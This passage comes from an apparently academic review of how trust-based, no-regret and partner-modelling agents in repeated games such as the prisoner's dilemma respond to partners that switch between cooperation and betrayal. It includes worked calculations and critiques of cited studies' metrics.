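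A partner's good record protects it for longer if the agent reacts more mildly to each defection. If each defection subtracts only 0.04 from trust, the pull toward *T̄* cancels this completely once trust is 0.4 below *T̄*, since 0.1 × 0.4 is 0.04. Trust therefore can't reach 0.5 until *T̄* has dropped to 0.9. Without the pull, 13 defections would have been enough, however long the good phase lasted.

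How long *T̄* takes to drop depends on how it is smoothed, but Chen and colleagues give no formula for this. If *T̄* is the average of trust over all past rounds, the agent in this example needs at least 25 defections after 100 good rounds and at least 100 after 400. As with the running average, a longer good phase then allows a longer betrayal. If *T̄* is an exponential average, the delay stops growing once the good phase is long enough to bring *T̄* to 1.

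The same term slows the recovery of trust in a partner that reforms. Suppose a long bad phase has brought *T* and *T̄* to −1, and each cooperative move adds 0.1. Without the third term, trust passes 0.5 after 16 cooperative moves. With it, trust can't rise above 0 until *T̄* starts to recover. If *T̄* is again the average over all past rounds, a partner that defected for 100 rounds must cooperate for more than 50 before the agent trusts it. Trust also has to move three times as far to rise from −1 to 0.5 as to fall from 1 to 0.5, so even an agent that weighs good and bad outcomes equally is much slower to forgive than to withdraw trust.

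### The tournament and its measure of success

In the tournament, ETL played against always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, a random player and the two delayed strategies. Each game used the standard payoffs and lasted 500 rounds. Every agent started from scratch in each game, so ETL could learn only within that game. Chen and colleagues counted a game as a success for any strategy that averaged more than 2.5 points per round.

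ETL had the highest success rate. Chen and colleagues report that it lost some early rounds to always defect and the delayed defector but then withdrew, which prevented long-term exploitation. They also report that trust rose with tit-for-tat and the delayed cooperator, and that play with both settled near mutual cooperation.

The paper doesn't report how long the delayed strategies waited before switching, the values of *α*, *β* and *γ*, or ETL's score against any single opponent. Its chart has one bar per strategy, which combines the results against all opponents. Readers can't work out a betrayal lag or a recovery lag from this, and the threshold of 2.5 makes the bars hard to interpret.

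To pass, a strategy must score more than 1,250 points in 500 rounds, an average of more than 2.5 per round. No strategy can pass against always defect, because a player facing it can average at most 1 point per round. A player that always cooperates and earns nothing therefore fails, and so does one that defends itself perfectly.

Against a delayed defector that cooperates for *m* rounds, always defect earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each later round. Its total is 500 + 4*m*, so it passes if *m* is at least 188. Tit-for-tat earns 3 in each of the first *m* rounds, 0 in the next and 1 in each round after that. Its total is 499 + 2*m*, so it passes only if *m* is at least 376. Against a delayed cooperator that defects for *m* rounds and then cooperates unconditionally, always defect scores 2,500 − 4*m* and tit-for-tat scores 1,501 − 2*m*. The table's remaining entries, for two more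 strategies, come from the same arithmetic.

| Strategy | Passes against a delayed defector if the good phase lasts | Passes against a delayed cooperator if the bad phase lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 188 rounds or more | 312 rounds or fewer |
| Grim trigger | 376 or more | 312 or fewer |
| Tit-for-tat | 376 or more | 125 or fewer |
| Always cooperate | 417 or more | 83 or fewer |

A strategy passes more easily the more it exploits its partner's cooperative rounds. If both switching opponents changed halfway, at round 251, always defect would pass against four of the six opponents: the two that switch, always cooperate and, in nearly every game, the random player, against which it averages 3. Tit-for-tat would pass against only always cooperate and another tit-for-tat, since it averages 2.25 against the random player and would fail against both opponents that switch.

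With a switch after 100 rounds, each would succeed with three. The unreported length of the first phase can therefore change the ranking of the strategies even if they play the same way. Part of the problem is that scripted opponents always reward defection. The threshold makes this worse by counting 2.4 and 0 equally as failures, and mutual cooperation at 3 and exploitation at 5 equally as successes.

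### Scores from an earlier version

Chen's master's thesis of March 2025 gives the scores against each opponent, which the later paper omits. Chen tested an earlier version of the algorithm, the Imitation Evolutionary Game Strategy (IE-GS), which has the same two memories and the same three terms in its trust update. The thesis doesn't state the length of the games either, but it can be worked out from tit-for-tat's scores. Tit-for-tat averaged 1.39 points per round against the delayed defector and 2.61 against the delayed cooperator, exactly what it would earn in 100 rounds with a switch after round 20.

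IE-GS averaged 1.47 and 2.75 against the same two opponents. Chen concluded that IE-GS had limited the damage from betrayal by losing trust gradually, and that it could rebuild trust, which Chen thought tit-for-tat could not do. The cooperation rates in the thesis suggest a different explanation.

If IE-GS cooperated *a* times in the 20 rounds before the delayed defector's switch and *b* times in the 80 rounds after it, its total score was 3*a* + 5(20 − *a*) + (80 − *b*), or 180 − 2*a* − *b*. The thesis gives a total of about 147 points and a cooperation rate of 23.38% over the 100 rounds, so *a* + *b* is 23.38. Solving the two equations gives *a* of about 9.6 and *b* of about 13.8. The same method works for the delayed cooperator.

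| | IE-GS | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed defector** | | |
| Defections in the 20 good rounds | about 10 | 0 |
| Cooperative moves in the 80 bad rounds | about 14 | 1 |
| Average score | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| **Delayed cooperator** | | |
| Cooperative moves in the 20 bad rounds | about 12 | 1 |
| Defections in the 80 good rounds | 13 or 14 | 1 |
| Average score | 2.75 | 2.61 |

Relative to tit-for-tat, IE-GS gained about 21 points by defecting on the delayed defector while it was still cooperating. It then lost about 13 of them because its trust fell gradually, which made it slower to stop cooperating after the betrayal. Against the delayed cooperator, IE-GS lost about 11 points by cooperating for longer while its partner was still defecting, and gained about 25 by defecting after the partner had started to cooperate. Tit-for-tat resumed cooperation after a single cooperative move. IE-GS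 responded more slowly to both switches but scored higher because it exploited cooperative partners more often.

These counts are only rough guides to the two lags, because IE-GS makes a few exploratory moves in every game. They also conflict with other results in the thesis. A delayed defector plays like always cooperate for its first 20 rounds, and IE-GS defected on always cooperate only two or three times in 100 rounds, so a fresh agent couldn't have defected ten times in those first 20. Likewise, IE-GS cooperated with always defect only four or five times in 100 rounds, but about 12 times in the 20 rounds when the delayed cooperator was also defecting.

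All of these figures would fit if the agents kept their trust from one game to the next. IE-GS would then have started each new game against the delayed defector already suspicious, and each new game against the delayed cooperator already trusting. Chen didn't report carrying trust over, and a difference in settings between the thesis's two tournaments might account for part of the mismatch. But IE-GS also defected against tit-for-tat in only about 2% of rounds in the same tournament as the delayed strategies. The later paper starts the agents fresh in every game, which would remove the problem, so its lags may differ from those in the table.

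The thesis also shows that a success rate can be a poor measure of trust. In the tournament with the delayed strategies, IE-GS had what Chen called a win rate of 66.5%, against 60% for tit-for-tat. These rates match the share of games in which each strategy averaged more than 2.5. Each played against IE-GS, tit-for-tat, the delayed cooperator, the delayed defector and a random player. No strategy could exceed 2.5 against the delayed defector, since even always defecting would have averaged only 1.8. Tit-for-tat exceeded it against the first three, which accounts for its 60%. IE-GS could do no better against those three, so its whole lead came from games with the random player, and it must have exceeded 2.5 in about a third of them.

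We can't tell whether ETL's lead in the later tournament had the same cause. If that tournament kept the first phase at 20 rounds, or at a fifth of the game, no strategy could have passed against the delayed defector, and both tit-for-tat and always defect would have passed against the delayed cooperator. In that case, neither result would have measured resistance to betrayal.

The thesis reports two different averages for tit-for-tat in its other tournament, against fixed strategies. Chen's table lists 2.07 for tit-for-tat and 2.44 for IE-GS, but the accompanying discussion gives both 2.44. The difference comes from the pairing between these two, where the table lists an average of 1.10 for tit-for-tat and 2.97 for IE-GS. Those scores can't come from the same games, because tit-for-tat never finishes more than 5 points behind its opponent.

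### Recovery after forced greed

Chen and colleagues tested recovery more directly in a game called Tower, based on the film *The Platform*. Four agents occupy four floors, and a platform carrying four units of food moves down from the top. Each agent may take 0, 1 or 2 units. There is enough food if everyone takes one unit, but each agent's reward is the amount it eats, with a penalty of 1 for starving. After each round the agents move to new floors at random.

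The thesis defines the success rate as the share of agents that take no more than one unit, so agents that chose among the three actions at random would score 67%. In ordinary training, ETL kept its success rate above 90%, while two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control, never settled on stable cooperation. Q-learning's success rate was between 30% and 70%, and Monte Carlo's was lower.

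To test recovery, Chen and colleagues forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, and the success rate stayed near zero. Once the agents could choose for themselves, ETL's success rate rose above 90% by about episode 3,000, roughly 2,800 episodes after the forced phase ended. Without the forced phase, ETL had been at that level almost from the start.

In the thesis, Chen also tried forced phases of 800 and 2,000 episodes. An index of how equally the agents shared the food recovered by about episode 1,000 after the shortest phase, 2,000 after the middle one and 3,000 after the longest. Chen concluded that longer greedy phases slow recovery. But recovery took about 800, 1,200 and 1,000 episodes from the end of each forced phase, with no clear trend. This is some evidence that a long bad phase does not affect *T̄* indefinitely, though the figures are approximate.

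The Tower experiment is less like delayed cooperation than it seems, because all four agents stopped being greedy at the same moment and then followed the same learning rule. No agent had to decide whether to trust a reformed neighbour while others were still taking too much, and none stayed greedy to exploit the rest. The result shows that a group of identical learners can leave a bad state together. An agent facing one reformed partner has a different problem, because its own continued defection may be the only remaining obstacle to cooperation.

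Chen and colleagues also don't report how any other learner responded to the same shock. They compared their learner with Q-learning and Monte Carlo only in training without forced greed, and the thesis has the same gap. Without a test of the same learner with its trust variable removed, we can't say how much of the recovery was due to trust. Chen and colleagues did make that comparison in a third game, where agents harvested shared resources on a grid. Over 30 runs, agents with the trust variable had fewer conflicts and left more resources than those without it, but no agent switched behaviour in that game.

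The thesis also gives the rule that set how much an agent ate, based on its trust and hunger. An agent with trust above 0.5 that wasn't too hungry took one unit. One that was very hungry or had trust below −0.3 took two, and the rest explored. Moderation at high trust was therefore part of the design, but the agents had to develop enough trust to trigger it. Any food that reached them helped build that trust, because support was the fraction of the original supply still on the platform.

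Faster trust updates worked better in Tower. With *α* at 0.1, the success rate settled above 90%, compared with about 80% at 0.05 and 75% at 0.01. Raising *β* from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the success rate from about 80% to over 90%. But a high *α* makes an agent quick to trust, and nobody in Tower was trying to exploit that, so these results don't show which values are safe against a delayed defector.

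Pant and Yu describe RecoveryRace-v0, a game in Coopetition-Gym where a player that has defected must cooperate for many steps in a row to restore trust, and where a single relapse can set it back by several times the number of steps it has already put in. Because trust is part of the environment, the game tests whether an offender can keep cooperating, but not whether a wary partner would learn to recognise this.

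### Five trust models against 47 opponents

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) compared several ways of calculating trust within one kind of learner. Each agent chose the action with the highest sum of three values: the reward it had learned to expect through reinforcement learning, an optional estimate from simulating later rounds, and an adjustment for trust. A neural network could also pass trust estimates between agents that had played the same opponent.

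Of the five models, personal trust used an exponential average of the opponent's moves. The TRAVOS-like model combined beta counts with reports from other agents, giving less weight to unreliable agents. The hearsay model used only reports. The Bayesian model estimated whether the opponent was a cooperator, a reciprocator or a defector. The adversarial model sent false reports to the others.

Each agent played 25 rounds against each of 47 strategies, and Babashov and Gini averaged the results over five random seeds. They grouped the opponents by type, including "deceptive" strategies and "probing" ones, which test whether they can defect without being punished. The table shows average total scores per game. An agent would score 75 if both players cooperated in every round.

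| Trust model | All opponents | Probing opponents | Deceptive opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVOS-like | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Hearsay | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Personal | 61.4 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Bayesian | 53.6 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial | 45.2 | 46.8 | 49.4 |

Babashov and Gini conclude that reports from others help an agent that has little direct experience with an opponent. But nearly all of the difference between personal trust and the two leading models comes from the probing opponents. Judging by the averages, there were only five of these, and six deceptive ones. Across all 47 opponents, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.69). After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant results were that the TRAVOS-like, hearsay and personal models beat the adversarial model.

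The top two rows, for the TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents, are also identical. They show the same average to three decimal places, the same variance across opponents and the same score against every type of opponent. The hearsay agent ignores direct experience and the TRAVOS-like agent uses it, so they should sometimes have disagreed. Either the difference in evidence never affected their moves or an error duplicated one set of results. Either way, the experiment can't show what direct experience adds to reports.

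The study also cannot show what trust adds to learning. Babashov and Gini acknowledge that they have no results for the learner without trust, or for versions without the simulated rounds or the neural network. They nevertheless credit simulation with making the agents more robust to deception. That claim doesn't have much support without evidence that agents lacking simulation do worse against the same opponents.

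Long-delayed betrayal was largely absent from the test. The closest strategy the paper describes is Prober, which defects once, cooperates for only two rounds, and then defects for good if the other player cooperated in both of those rounds. Another strategy, Joss, mostly plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects unprovoked. The paper also calls Soft Grudger deceptive, although it describes the strategy as cooperating until the other player defects. None of the strategies described defects for a long time and then becomes reliably cooperative.

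The payoffs are a more basic problem. Babashov and Gini use the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, except that each player loses 1 point for mutual defection instead of gaining 1. Against a defector, it is now better to cooperate and get 0, so defecting is no longer always the better move. This makes the game chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

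In chicken, an agent that stops cooperating with a betrayer loses by doing so unless this changes the betrayer's behaviour. Comparing two agents that play against Prober shows how much this matters. One cooperates for the first four rounds and then defects for the remaining 21, and the other cooperates for all 25.

| | Standard payoffs | Babashov and Gini's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops cooperating after round 4 | 27 | −15 |
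| Never stops cooperating | 6 | 6 |

The agent that recognises the betrayal scores 21 points more than the one that doesn't with standard payoffs, but 21 points less with these. The security level also changes to 0, which a player can guarantee by always cooperating, so an agent that lets Prober exploit it to the end still finishes above that level.

A low score against probing or deceptive opponents could mean that an agent failed to detect betrayal, or that it detected betrayal and lost points by responding. Babashov and Gini attribute the adversarial agent's poor results to getting stuck in mutual defection. With the game's payoffs, 25 rounds of mutual defection leave each player at −25, while either could have scored at least 0 by cooperating.

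Babashov and Gini also acknowledge that a high total score can come from exploiting partners, so they recommend reporting cooperation rates and the players' combined payoff too. For opponents that switch, the cooperation rates would need to be reported separately for the rounds before and after the switch. With the delayed cooperator, IE-GS cooperated in 79% of rounds and tit-for-tat in 80%, but after that partner began cooperating, IE-GS defected 13 or 14 times and tit-for-tat only once.

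## Can an opponent exploit a standard learning algorithm by behaving well first?

The agents in the last two sections cooperated when a trust variable was high enough. Instead of using a trust variable, standard learning algorithms keep a running score for each of their own actions and favour whichever has scored best. Because these rules are simple, theorists can prove how much an opponent gains by behaving one way for a long time and then switching. The opponent gains almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner soon defects against everyone, but it can gain a great deal in games with three or more actions.

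### Regret and past averages

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the opponent's moves held fixed. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round approaches zero whatever the opponent does.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the main methods. One of them, exponential weights, picks actions at random in proportion to weights that grow with the points each action would have earned so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 5, Hartline's bound limits the average regret of a well-tuned version to 0.083 per round after 10,000 rounds. A simpler rule, follow the leader, always plays the action with the highest total so far. It has no such guarantee, because an opponent that can predict its next move can make that move earn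 nothing. Hartline proves that every deterministic rule has this weakness.

Both rules are mean-based if exponential weights is tuned in the usual way. A mean-based learner almost always plays the action with the best average payoff over all past rounds, so it responds slowly to change. Suppose action A yields 1 point per round for 60 rounds and 0 afterwards, while action B yields 0 for 60 rounds and 1 afterwards. A leads by 60 points after round 60, so a learner that started with A and follows the leader keeps playing A until round 120.

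If the game ends after 100 rounds, this learner has earned 60 points. Always playing A would also have earned 60, and always playing B would have earned 40, so its regret is zero. A player that changed to B at the switch would have earned 100, but regret only compares the learner with players that repeat one action throughout. A learner can therefore have zero regret and still take as long to respond to a switch as the running-average trust agent did.

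### Why the learner defects in the prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the trust agent, which averaged its partner's good moves, a mean-based learner averages the payoffs of its own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection's lead over cooperation grows every round, by 2 points if the partner cooperates and by 1 if it defects. A long good phase therefore makes the learner more likely to defect.

On a fast setting, exponential weights doubles an action's weight for every 5 points. Against a partner that always cooperates, this learner cooperates with probability 50% in the first round and 6% after ten rounds. On average, it cooperates about 2.8 times in the whole game, however long the game lasts. If a delayed defector cooperates for 100 rounds before defecting, the learner will already have defected in most of those rounds.

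The same holds for any no-regret learner that chooses single moves. Each time it cooperates, its regret grows by at least 1 point, so the number of times it cooperates can't exceed its regret. The opponent earns at most 5 points in a round where the learner cooperates and at most 1 where it defects. If regret per round approaches zero, the opponent's average can't stay above the 1 point it would get from mutual defection.

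Recovery fails for the same reason. The learner keeps defecting against a delayed cooperator, whether that partner follows a script or starts to reciprocate once it reforms. With a reciprocator, the learner misses the gains from cooperation, but its totals don't include this loss because it calculates them as if the partner's moves would be the same whatever it did. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) similarly argues that, in an economic setting, calling low regret a form of robustness can be misleading if the opponent adapts to the learner. Other definitions of regret account for the opponent's reactions, but the standard algorithms don't use them.

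### A switch halfway through

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent can earn if it knows what kind of algorithm the learner uses. They compared its earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent could earn per round by committing to one action, or to fixed probabilities for its actions, if the learner then chose the best reply. They prove that an opponent can earn at least about this much against any no-regret learner by repeating a slightly adjusted version of the strategy it would commit to, as long as the learner has no dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative.

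Deng and colleagues constructed the following game to show that the opponent can earn more by switching. The opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first, then the learner's. The 0.1 stands for a small number that they tie to the precision of the learner's algorithm.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
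| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 points per round. If the opponent commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right and exactly 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

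Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the opponent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned by each point in the game.

| | After 500 rounds | After 550 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 0 | −450 |
| Mid | −500 | −450 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that picks the action with the highest total so far plays Left for about 550 rounds and Right for the remaining 450. The opponent gets nothing while the learner plays Left and 2 points per round after that, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round. Commitment would earn the opponent 0. The average approaches 1 as the small number shrinks. Standard mean-based algorithms choose partly at random, but Deng and colleagues show that the randomness affects only a vanishing share of the rounds.

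Throughout the second half, Mid would have earned the learner 1 point per round and made the opponent lose 2. The learner never plays it, because Mid's average score is still very low from the 500 rounds in which the opponent played Top. The opponent gains by lowering that average before the learner needs Mid, its best defence. The opponent builds little goodwill before it switches, because the learner earns very little during the Top phase.

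This result depends on the learner weighting all past rounds equally. Suppose it instead follows an exponential average with a rate of 0.1. Once a long Top phase ends, the learner moves to Right after one round of Bottom and to Mid after seven, so the opponent gains 12 points instead of 900. The opponent can't profitably repeat the manoeuvre, because bringing the learner back to Left would mean playing Top against Right for many rounds and losing 2 points each time. But this learning rule is deterministic, so by Hartline's theorem some other sequence of payoffs would give it regret proportional to the number of rounds.

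Switching once halfway isn't always the opponent's best plan. Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's problem as steering the learner's running totals, and leave open how to find the best way to do it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that planning the whole sequence can be computationally hard even when the opponent knows the learner's algorithm. Simple attacks can still work, though, since the opponent in this game needed only one well-timed switch.

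### Swap regret

The learner's ordinary regret in the three-action game is zero. The learner gained 50 points from Left in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds, and then earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0.

Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single alternative in the rounds when it chose that action, then adds up these amounts. Here, no other action would have earned more in the 550 rounds when the learner played Left. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, Mid would have earned 450 points more. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, and it would grow in proportion to the length of the game.

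Learners can avoid this by keeping their swap regret low. Blum and Mansour showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one whose swap regret per round also approaches zero, and Deng and colleagues proved that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent played Top some share of the time and Bottom the rest. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right was close to the best reply to that mixture. The opponent therefore earned about as much as it would have by committing to the mixture, which can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to Left and Mid.

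With only two actions, a learner gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. Replacing every A with B is the same as always playing B, and ordinary regret already compares the learner's result with that alternative. The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, but Deng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that none of the learner's actions is dominated. Counting the learner's cooperative moves, as above, directly gives the same ceiling of 1 point per round.

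The gain also disappears in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner earns about as much as its best fixed reply would have earned against the opponent's overall mixture of moves. The opponent gets the rest of the fixed total, so it can't earn more by switching than it would have with the best mixture.

Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, report a converse that Mansour and colleagues proved in 2022. If a learner's swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value against it in some game, though not necessarily the one the learner is playing. For auctions where the highest bidder pays its own bid, Rubinstein and Zhao found that an opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based bidder if the opponent knows what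 the item is worth to that bidder, but sometimes can if that worth is private and changes from round to round.

The protection covers one learner facing one opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example with two learners that both use Blum and Mansour's method. Each learner is rewarded for matching a third player's action, while the third player is rewarded when the two learners choose differently. The learners compute the same probabilities from the same history but draw their actions independently. The third player can keep those probabilities far enough from 0 and 1 that the learners choose differently in a share of rounds that does not shrink to zero, even though neither has swap regret on its own.

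### Paying well, then paying nothing

The three-action game shows that an opponent can gain by switching, but its payoffs are artificial. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a more familiar kind of betrayal, in which an employer promises a worker a share of the value of each success. The worker uses a mean-based algorithm to decide how hard to work. Both know what kind of job it is, but the employer can change the share in any round.

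In their example, a success is worth 1 to the employer. The worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. Giving the worker one third of the value of a success is just enough to make moderate effort worthwhile, and two thirds is just enough for full effort. If the employer never changes the share, the most it can earn is 1/3 per round, which either of these shares achieves.

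Suppose instead that the job lasts 1,200 rounds, and the employer pays slightly more than two thirds for the first 600 rounds, then nothing. The worker's running totals, rounded to the nearest point, are as follows.

| | After 600 paid rounds | After 300 unpaid rounds | After 600 unpaid rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Full effort | 100 | −50 | −200 |

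The worker makes full effort while the employer pays. When the pay stops, full effort loses value three times as fast as moderate effort, so the worker drops to moderate effort almost at once. It then works unpaid for another 600 rounds, because the total for moderate effort stays above zero until the end. The employer earns 200 points in the paid half and 300 in the unpaid half. These 500 points are 25% more than the 400 it would have earned from the best unchanging contract.

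Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the worker's effort falls level by level once the pay stops. They prove that some free-fall contract is optimal against a mean-based worker whenever the employer can change its offer only by scaling the same payments up or down. This condition holds for every job whose only outcomes are success and failure. While the worker's effort stays the same, the timing of pay doesn't matter to the employer, but earlier pay raises the worker's past average and can keep its effort higher for longer. The employer therefore does best to pay everything at the start.

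Free fall is not always optimal when the employer can set the pay for several outcomes separately. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a job with four levels of effort and four outcomes where the best free-fall contract earns the employer at most 0.753 per round, while another contract that changes over time earns at least 0.764. If the worker has no swap regret, the employer gains nothing in the long run by changing the contract, whatever the job.

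The employer also has to know roughly when the job will end. In the example, the worker stops working around round 1,200. If the job continues to round 1,500 without pay, the employer's total is still 500, an average of 1/3, and it would have done as well by never changing the contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that for any fixed percentage advantage over the best unchanging contract, there is a range of possible job lengths so wide that no scheme can guarantee that advantage for every length in the range. The longest job in the range is a finite multiple of the shortest, so the problem remains even for very long jobs. But if the employer can ever gain by changing the contract, it can still guarantee some smaller advantage for every job length in any given range.

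An employer that restores the worker's pay must wait for effort to return. By round 1,500, the total for moderate effort has fallen to −50. If the employer now offers two thirds again, that total rises by 1/6 per round, so the worker does nothing for another 300 rounds. This recovery requires the worker to see what moderate effort would have earned. A worker that learns only from the actions it takes would need to try working occasionally to discover that the pay had returned.

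### Exploitable or predictable?

Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, dispute the conclusion that mean-based learners are exploitable. They calculate the learner's regret in the three-action game and find that it need not grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner may lose points in periods when the totals are too close for the mean-based rule to determine its choice, but these losses are at most 1.5√*γ* + 2*γ* per round, where *γ* measures the algorithm's imprecision. This bound approaches zero as *γ* does. In the example above, √*γ* is 0.1, so the bound is 0.17 per round. They conclude that such learners are not necessarily exploitable, but are more predictable than other no-regret learners.

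Their calculation is right, but a learner can have low regret and still lose a lot to an opponent that switches. Low regret guarantees only that the learner's average will not stay below its security level. In both games above, that level is 0, which is what the learner earned. To judge whether the learner was harmed, we also need to know what it would have earned if the opponent had gained nothing by switching and had used its best fixed policy instead.

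In a third case, an auction, Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can take almost the whole value of its items from a mean-based buyer. As Durmann and Kleber describe it, the seller first offers low prices so that the buyer learns to bid aggressively, and then raises them. Suppose each item is worth 2 or 3 to the buyer with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. The seller's best fixed price is 2, because the buyer always accepts it, while a price of 3 would sell only half the time and earn 1.5 on average. At a fixed price of 2, the buyer gains 0.5 per round on average, almost all of which it loses under the manipulation.

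| | Opponent, fixed policy | Opponent, switching | Learner, fixed policy | Learner, opponent switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | 0 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |
| Contract | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0 or 0.17 | 0 |
| Auction | 2 | almost 2.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 |

In the three-action game, the opponent gains 0.9 and the learner loses at most 0.1 as a result, so "predictable" is a fair description. The learner could have earned 1 point per round by playing Mid in the second half, but an opponent using its best fixed policy would not have played Bottom often enough to make Mid profitable.

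Guruganesh and colleagues say that the employer's extra profit in their example came at the worker's expense. This is true if the employer would otherwise have paid a share of two thirds, which would have left the worker with 1/6 per round. But a share of one third is just as profitable for the employer as two thirds, and it leaves the worker with nothing, as the free-fall contract does, so the worker loses nothing by that comparison.

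The auction is harder to describe as mere predictability, because the buyer loses its entire surplus. Yet Durmann and Kleber note that Braverman and colleagues found no ordinary regret there either, so low regret can't distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. Swap regret indicates that an opponent may have room to gain, and Durmann and Kleber acknowledge that earlier results suggest mean-based learners have a closely related kind of regret. But swap regret can't show whether the opponent's gain comes from the learner's loss, since it was large in the three-action game, where the learner lost almost nothing.

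Some mean-based learners do not have low ordinary regret. Durmann and Kleber construct an example in which the learner chooses between two actions with alternating payoffs. The average payoffs stay so close together that the mean-based rule never applies, and the learner picks the wrong action every time. They also prove that a version of EXP3, a standard algorithm that uses only the payoffs of the actions it takes, is both mean-based and free of regret in the long run.

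Letting the opponent beat the Stackelberg value can benefit the learner. Guruganesh and colleagues describe a family of jobs in which the best unchanging contract produces little effort, because the employer would have to give the worker almost all the extra value that more effort creates. A free-fall contract makes high effort worth paying for at first, since the employer can profit from unpaid work later. Both sides end up with more than under the unchanging contract. A worker with no swap regret would have kept the employer from gaining this way, and would have earned less.

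*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives a smaller example. When the learner has no swap regret, it earns 3 points per round and its opponent earns 1. Against another no-regret algorithm, the opponent can reach a mix of outcomes that gives it 2 points per round and the learner 5. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) likewise finds games in which a player facing a learner with no swap regret can never do better, and may do worse, by limiting itself to algorithms with no swap regret. Whether a learner should stop its opponent from gaining by switching therefore depends on the game and on what the opponent would do if switching no longer helped it.

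## How well do agents that model their partner notice a switch?

The learners in the last section kept a running score for each of their own actions but did not model the other player. An agent can instead estimate what kind of partner it is facing and choose its moves to suit. In principle, such an agent can recognise that its partner has changed and disregard the old record, however long it is. But it usually needs several observations to tell a change from an accident, and a partner can exploit the delay.

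### Why one defection isn't enough

Suppose an agent considers only two types of partner. A cooperator cooperates in 95% of rounds and defects by accident in the other 5%, and a defector does the reverse. A defector is therefore 19 times as likely to defect as a cooperator is. By Bayes' rule, each defection multiplies the odds that the partner is a defector by 19, and each cooperative move divides them by 19. The agent starts with even odds and stops cooperating when the probability that the partner is a defector rises above one half.

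If the agent assumes that its partner's type never changes, one cooperative move exactly cancels one defection, so the agent behaves just like the running-average agent.

Now suppose the agent assumes a 1% chance that the partner changes type before each round. Even after thousands of cooperative moves, it still sees at least a 1% chance of facing a defector in the next round. One defection raises this probability to about 17%, and a second to about 80%. The betrayal lag is therefore 2 after any long good phase, and by symmetry the recovery lag after a long bad phase is also 2.

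| Share of moves that don't fit the partner's type | Assumed chance of a change per round | Betrayal lag after 100 good rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 101 |
| 5% | 1% | 2 |
| 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 1% | 5 |

An agent that expects its partner to change often responds to the first defection, so it also responds to every accidental one. When each move reveals less about the partner's type, as in the last row, the agent needs to see more moves to detect a switch.

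A partner that knows how the agent works can exploit it without being detected. Suppose the agent assumes that a cooperator defects by accident in 5% of rounds and that its partner has a 1% chance of switching type each round. The partner defects in every third round. Each defection raises the agent's estimated probability that the partner is a defector to about 18%, and the next two cooperative moves bring it back down to almost nothing. The agent therefore never stops cooperating, and it averages 2 points per round while the partner averages 3.67. Over many rounds, the partner's defections are far too frequent to be accidents. But the agent considers only two types, cooperator and defector, and it treats each defection as a separate accident. Adding a third type that defects a third of the time would let the agent detect this partner, though it might then miss another pattern.

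### Partners that keep switching

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2016) developed a Bayesian method for identifying and tracking opponents that switch, and Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers (2017) worked on faster detection. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) objected that this line of work relied on hand-crafted descriptions of the game and on tables of values that become unmanageable in large games. They built a deep reinforcement learner for two games that players observe as images, where cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single move.

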